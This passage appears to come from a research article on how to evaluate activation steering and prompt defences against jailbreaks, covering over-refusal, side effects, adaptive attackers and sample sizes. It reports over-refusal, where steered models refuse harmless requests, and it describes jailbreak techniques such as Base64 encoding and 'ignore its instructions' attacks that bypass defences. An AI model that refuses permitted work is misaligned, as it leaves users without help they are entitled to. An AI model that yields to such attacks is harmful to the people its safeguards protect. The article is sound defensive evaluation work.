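Comparing methods at the same rate of over-refusal can remove an apparent advantage. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, steering the refusal feature at the weaker setting led the model to refuse more harmful requests than a system prompt did, by over 20 percentage points, but refusals of harmless requests were also over 20 points higher. They did not test a setting that matched the prompt's over-refusal. A straight line between their results for no steering and for the weaker setting suggests that such a setting would refuse about 70% of harmful requests, the same as the prompt.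 This estimate is rough because the true curve may bend, but steering's apparent advantage could come from a general increase in refusals.

An evaluation should also detect refusals that don't use stock phrases. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* looks for such phrases, so it would miss a bland answer that avoids the question, such as the steered hacker's advice to use strong passwords. The harmless requests should include some that closely resemble the harmful ones, because steering is most likely to go wrong on those.

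An evaluation should also match methods on quality in the same way. Yang and colleagues plotted how strongly each method expressed a concept against the average of eleven side effects, covering fluency, ability, bias and safety. No activation steering method, on either model, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. One of Heyman and Vandeputte's methods beat prompting on the *AxBench* score, which counts only relevance and fluency as side effects, but not when the wider set was counted. The average gives every side effect equal weight, so an operator who cares much more about jailbreaks than about mathematics might rank the methods differently. The user's prompts in this comparison did not oppose the concept, so it gives little evidence about which method would withstand an attack.

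At least some of the tests of quality should play no part in choosing the steering strength, because a strength that preserves accuracy on some benchmarks can lower it on others. Raj chose strengths to keep losses on tests of knowledge and reasoning to at most three percentage points, but those strengths lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 10.2 points on average. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, though, and only 14 of the 56 individual results were clear drops.

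An evaluation must also count replies that run past the length limit. Raj left out 12 of 288 sets of free-text replies because each contained at least one such reply. Excluding them makes sense when a judge is rating how sycophantic the replies are, but in a comparison of defences it would hide a failure that users would notice.

### What to measure

Multiple-choice questions are convenient but can be badly misleading. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward corrigibility and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model chose the answer that authorised the change when it was given two lettered options, but when it was asked the same question without them, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

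Even a free-text reply shows only part of the effect of steering. In another of their examples, the model had to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year, and a vector pushed it toward the immediate reward. The reply chose to wait, but steering had raised the probability of "immediate" just before the choice to 0.39, equal to that of "latter". Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten likeliest words. Another random draw could have produced the opposite answer. An evaluation should therefore report both the behaviour over several draws and the shift in log-odds, since a large shift can leave the answer unchanged.

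An evaluation should report results for individual requests as well as averages, because averages hide the anti-steerable inputs, on which the vector pushes the wrong way. Averages also hide the attacks that work best, which are the ones an attacker will use, so Ding and colleagues judge robustness by the worst condition. Llama 2 13B Chat, steered toward refusal, kept 95% of its original score on average across their conditions but only 64% in the worst. That condition was Base64, so the 64% figure has the problem described above, but judging robustness by the worst condition is still sound.

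An evaluation should test several steering strengths and prompt lengths, because a single setting can fall on either side of the point where behaviour flips. *Genesis Steering* (2026) raises the strength in steps of 1 and records where each reply flips between refusal and compliance. With one vector for the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu 3, the median flip came at a strength of 5 on two sets of harmful requests and between 1 and 4 on three sets of harmless ones. It also counts the requests whose replies turn to nonsense before they flip, which made up 1% of requests with that vector and 6% with another. The same procedure would work for the number of examples in a many-shot prompt, where the flip can also be sudden.

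An evaluation also has to cover multiple turns. In the 20-turn test by Xenos and colleagues, the system prompt's success rate fell from 91% to 71%, which a first-turn test would have missed. The simulated user in that test never argued, but Liscio and colleagues included one who did, and some of the effects they saw on the first turn had largely disappeared by the second.

People need to check a sample of the graded replies from every control, including replies that steering has made strange, because two language models can make the same mistake. Ong and colleagues used a language model to grade replies, and a second model from another family agreed with it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But blind human ratings reproduced the first model's ordering on only four of fifteen main behaviours.

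### Fixed settings and stated attackers

An evaluation should use separate data for making the steering vector, choosing the layer and strength, and testing. If researchers choose the layer and strength by looking at the test results, the best setting will look better than it is. The final test should also include kinds of attack that the researchers did not use earlier.

Raj followed this procedure for ordinary questions. The intended effect of steering barely changed on new questions, averaging 0.125 when the settings were chosen and 0.124 afterwards. Ability was preserved much less reliably. With an allowed loss of one percentage point, 24 settings had seemed both useful and harmless, but only 9 of them passed again on new data. With an allowed loss of three points, 40 of 55 passed again. Raj acknowledges that some of the failures at the stricter limit reflect statistical noise, because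 a one-point loss is hard to rule out with about 1,500 questions.

An evaluation with adaptive attackers has to specify how many attempts they get and what they know, which can range from the replies alone to the exact vector and weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so resisting a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of robustness. The attacker should also make the same effort against every control. The comparison favours steering if the attacker only tells the model to ignore its instructions, and it would favour the prompt if the attacker tuned an attack against the steered model and then reused it on the prompted one.

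### How many requests are enough

Suppose that under attack 40% of answers are harmful with steering and 50% with a prompt defence, each measured on 100 different requests. The 95% margin of error on the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With p₁ = 0.4, p₂ = 0.5 and n = 100, the square root is 0.07 and the margin is about 14 points. The true difference could be anywhere from 24 points in favour of steering to 4 points in favour of the prompt. If steering's true advantage were 10 points, a study of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about three times in ten. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 750 requests for each control.

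Testing both controls on the same requests can greatly reduce the number of requests needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing the overall averages. Suppose that out of 100 shared requests, 35 get a harmful answer under both controls, 5 only with steering and 15 only with the prompt. The totals are again 40 and 50, but the margin of error is now about 8.5 points, and about 290 requests would reduce it to 5. This improvement depends on the two controls failing on mostly the same requests. If their failures are unrelated, the margin stays at 14.

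Comparing how much two controls lose under attack is harder than comparing how well they perform under attack, because it involves four measured rates instead of two. If all four are near 50% and each is measured on different requests, a margin of error of 5 points takes about 1,500 requests per rate.

A model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the others, so seven versions of a request are not seven independent tests. If the correlation between versions is 0.5, 700 prompts made from 100 requests in seven versions each carry about as much information as 175 separate requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

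A study that compares many methods will also find some differences by chance. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### What existing evaluations cover

Pres and colleagues were early to argue that evaluations of steering needed common standards. They asked for realistic free-text settings, attention to the model's probabilities, scores that allow comparison between behaviours, and a baseline. Their own procedure only partly meets the first standard, because it measures the probability the steered model assigns to replies written by GPT-4 and doesn't grade replies the steered model writes itself. It does measure separately whether steering makes good replies more likely and whether it makes bad ones less likely. The vector against hallucination,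 for example, worked mainly by making hallucinated replies less likely.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, built a much broader benchmark of side effects, with 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety. In the 2026 version, they steered models to reduce hallucination, bias or refusal and measured what else changed. Reasoning barely changed, while social behaviours such as sycophancy worsened by up to 76%. Their summary measure squares each change, so an unintended improvement counts as much as an unintended loss.

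They leave out steering toward refusal, the case a defender cares about most. They say it makes models refuse everything. That is true of a plain vector, but selective methods such as the learned map in *AlphaSteer* avoid most of the unnecessary refusals. They also say their models already comply with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, so there is little left to improve. That holds for plain requests, but there is still plenty to improve against jailbreaks.

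Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tries to identify troublesome steering directions before anyone uses them. Duan took 300 sparse-autoencoder features from each of four models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters and computed simple statistics, such as how close a feature's direction lies to those of other features. These statistics predicted how consistently a feature would act across contexts and how many other features it would disturb. In Llama 3.1 8B, features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer others, relative to the size of their effect, than features predicted to be messy, but they did not act significantly more consistently. In the smallest model, the pattern was the opposite. The method could help choose candidates for testing, but the study did not test a defence, since it used only 48-token Wikipedia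 passages and no conversations.

The next table compares six evaluations with the requirements.

| Requirement | Pres and colleagues | Siu and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Liscio and colleagues | Duan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with prompting | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opposing prompts | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Over-refusal and quality | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
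| Spread across inputs | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Range of strengths | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Many turns | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Grades the model's own free text | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Settings fixed on separate data | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Adaptive attackers | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Liscio and colleagues come closest to the crossed design. They paired either steering or a system prompt with a user who pushed toward the same value or the opposing one. But they tested neither method with a neutral user and never combined the two, and their users argued about values instead of asking for harmful help. They get only "partly" for free text because they measured values from activations and had a judge grade only the coherence of the replies. Yang and colleagues have the best comparison of side effects, but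 they chose each method's strength using the same English prompts on which they reported its score. None of the six studies includes attackers who adapt to the steering.

### A smaller test

The obvious objection is that this evaluation is too large for anyone to run. Testing the prompt defence in two positions brings the number of controls to five. With three kinds of prompt and 750 harmful and 750 harmless requests, one model must generate 22,500 replies. Testing the two controls that use steering at five strengths, and everything at four context lengths, raises the total to 234,000, not counting long conversations or adaptive attacks.

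That is a lot of work, but it is feasible for models of the size that most of these studies use. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 steered replies for each of three models and scored every reply on 67 behaviours. Liscio and colleagues ran 2,850 conversations of ten turns. Human grading and repeated attacks are harder to scale, so the objection applies more strongly to them.

Much of the full test can also use smaller samples. About a hundred requests are enough to find roughly where behaviour flips as strength or context length rises, and only the matched setting needs the full sample. The forecasts by Ong and colleagues, which can help decide which side effects to measure first, need only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model.

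A minimum version could keep four controls (none, steering, a prompt defence and both). It would choose the prompt defence's position and the steering strength on separate data, with over-refusal matched, and would need about 9,600 replies per model.

| Part of the test | Requests | Replies for four controls |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, with neutral and opposing prompts | 300 | 2,400 |
| Harmless requests that resemble them | 300 | 1,200 |
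| Ten-turn conversations with a user who pushes back | 50 | 2,000 |
| An attacker with 20 attempts at each request | 50 | 4,000 |

Some of the opposing prompts should contain long runs of examples, and a person should grade a few hundred of the replies. If the controls fail on the same requests as often as in the paired example, the first part has a margin of error just under 5 points. The parts with 50 requests have margins of about 12 points, which are small enough to detect a collapse but too large to rank two similar defences.

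This version omits the supportive prompts and the full curves, and its results can't support claims about other models. A team that has to cut further should shorten the conversations or give the attacker fewer attempts, but keep the unsteered model and the harmless requests. The team needs the unsteered model to tell whether steering helped, and the harmless requests to tell whether it did more than make the model refuse.
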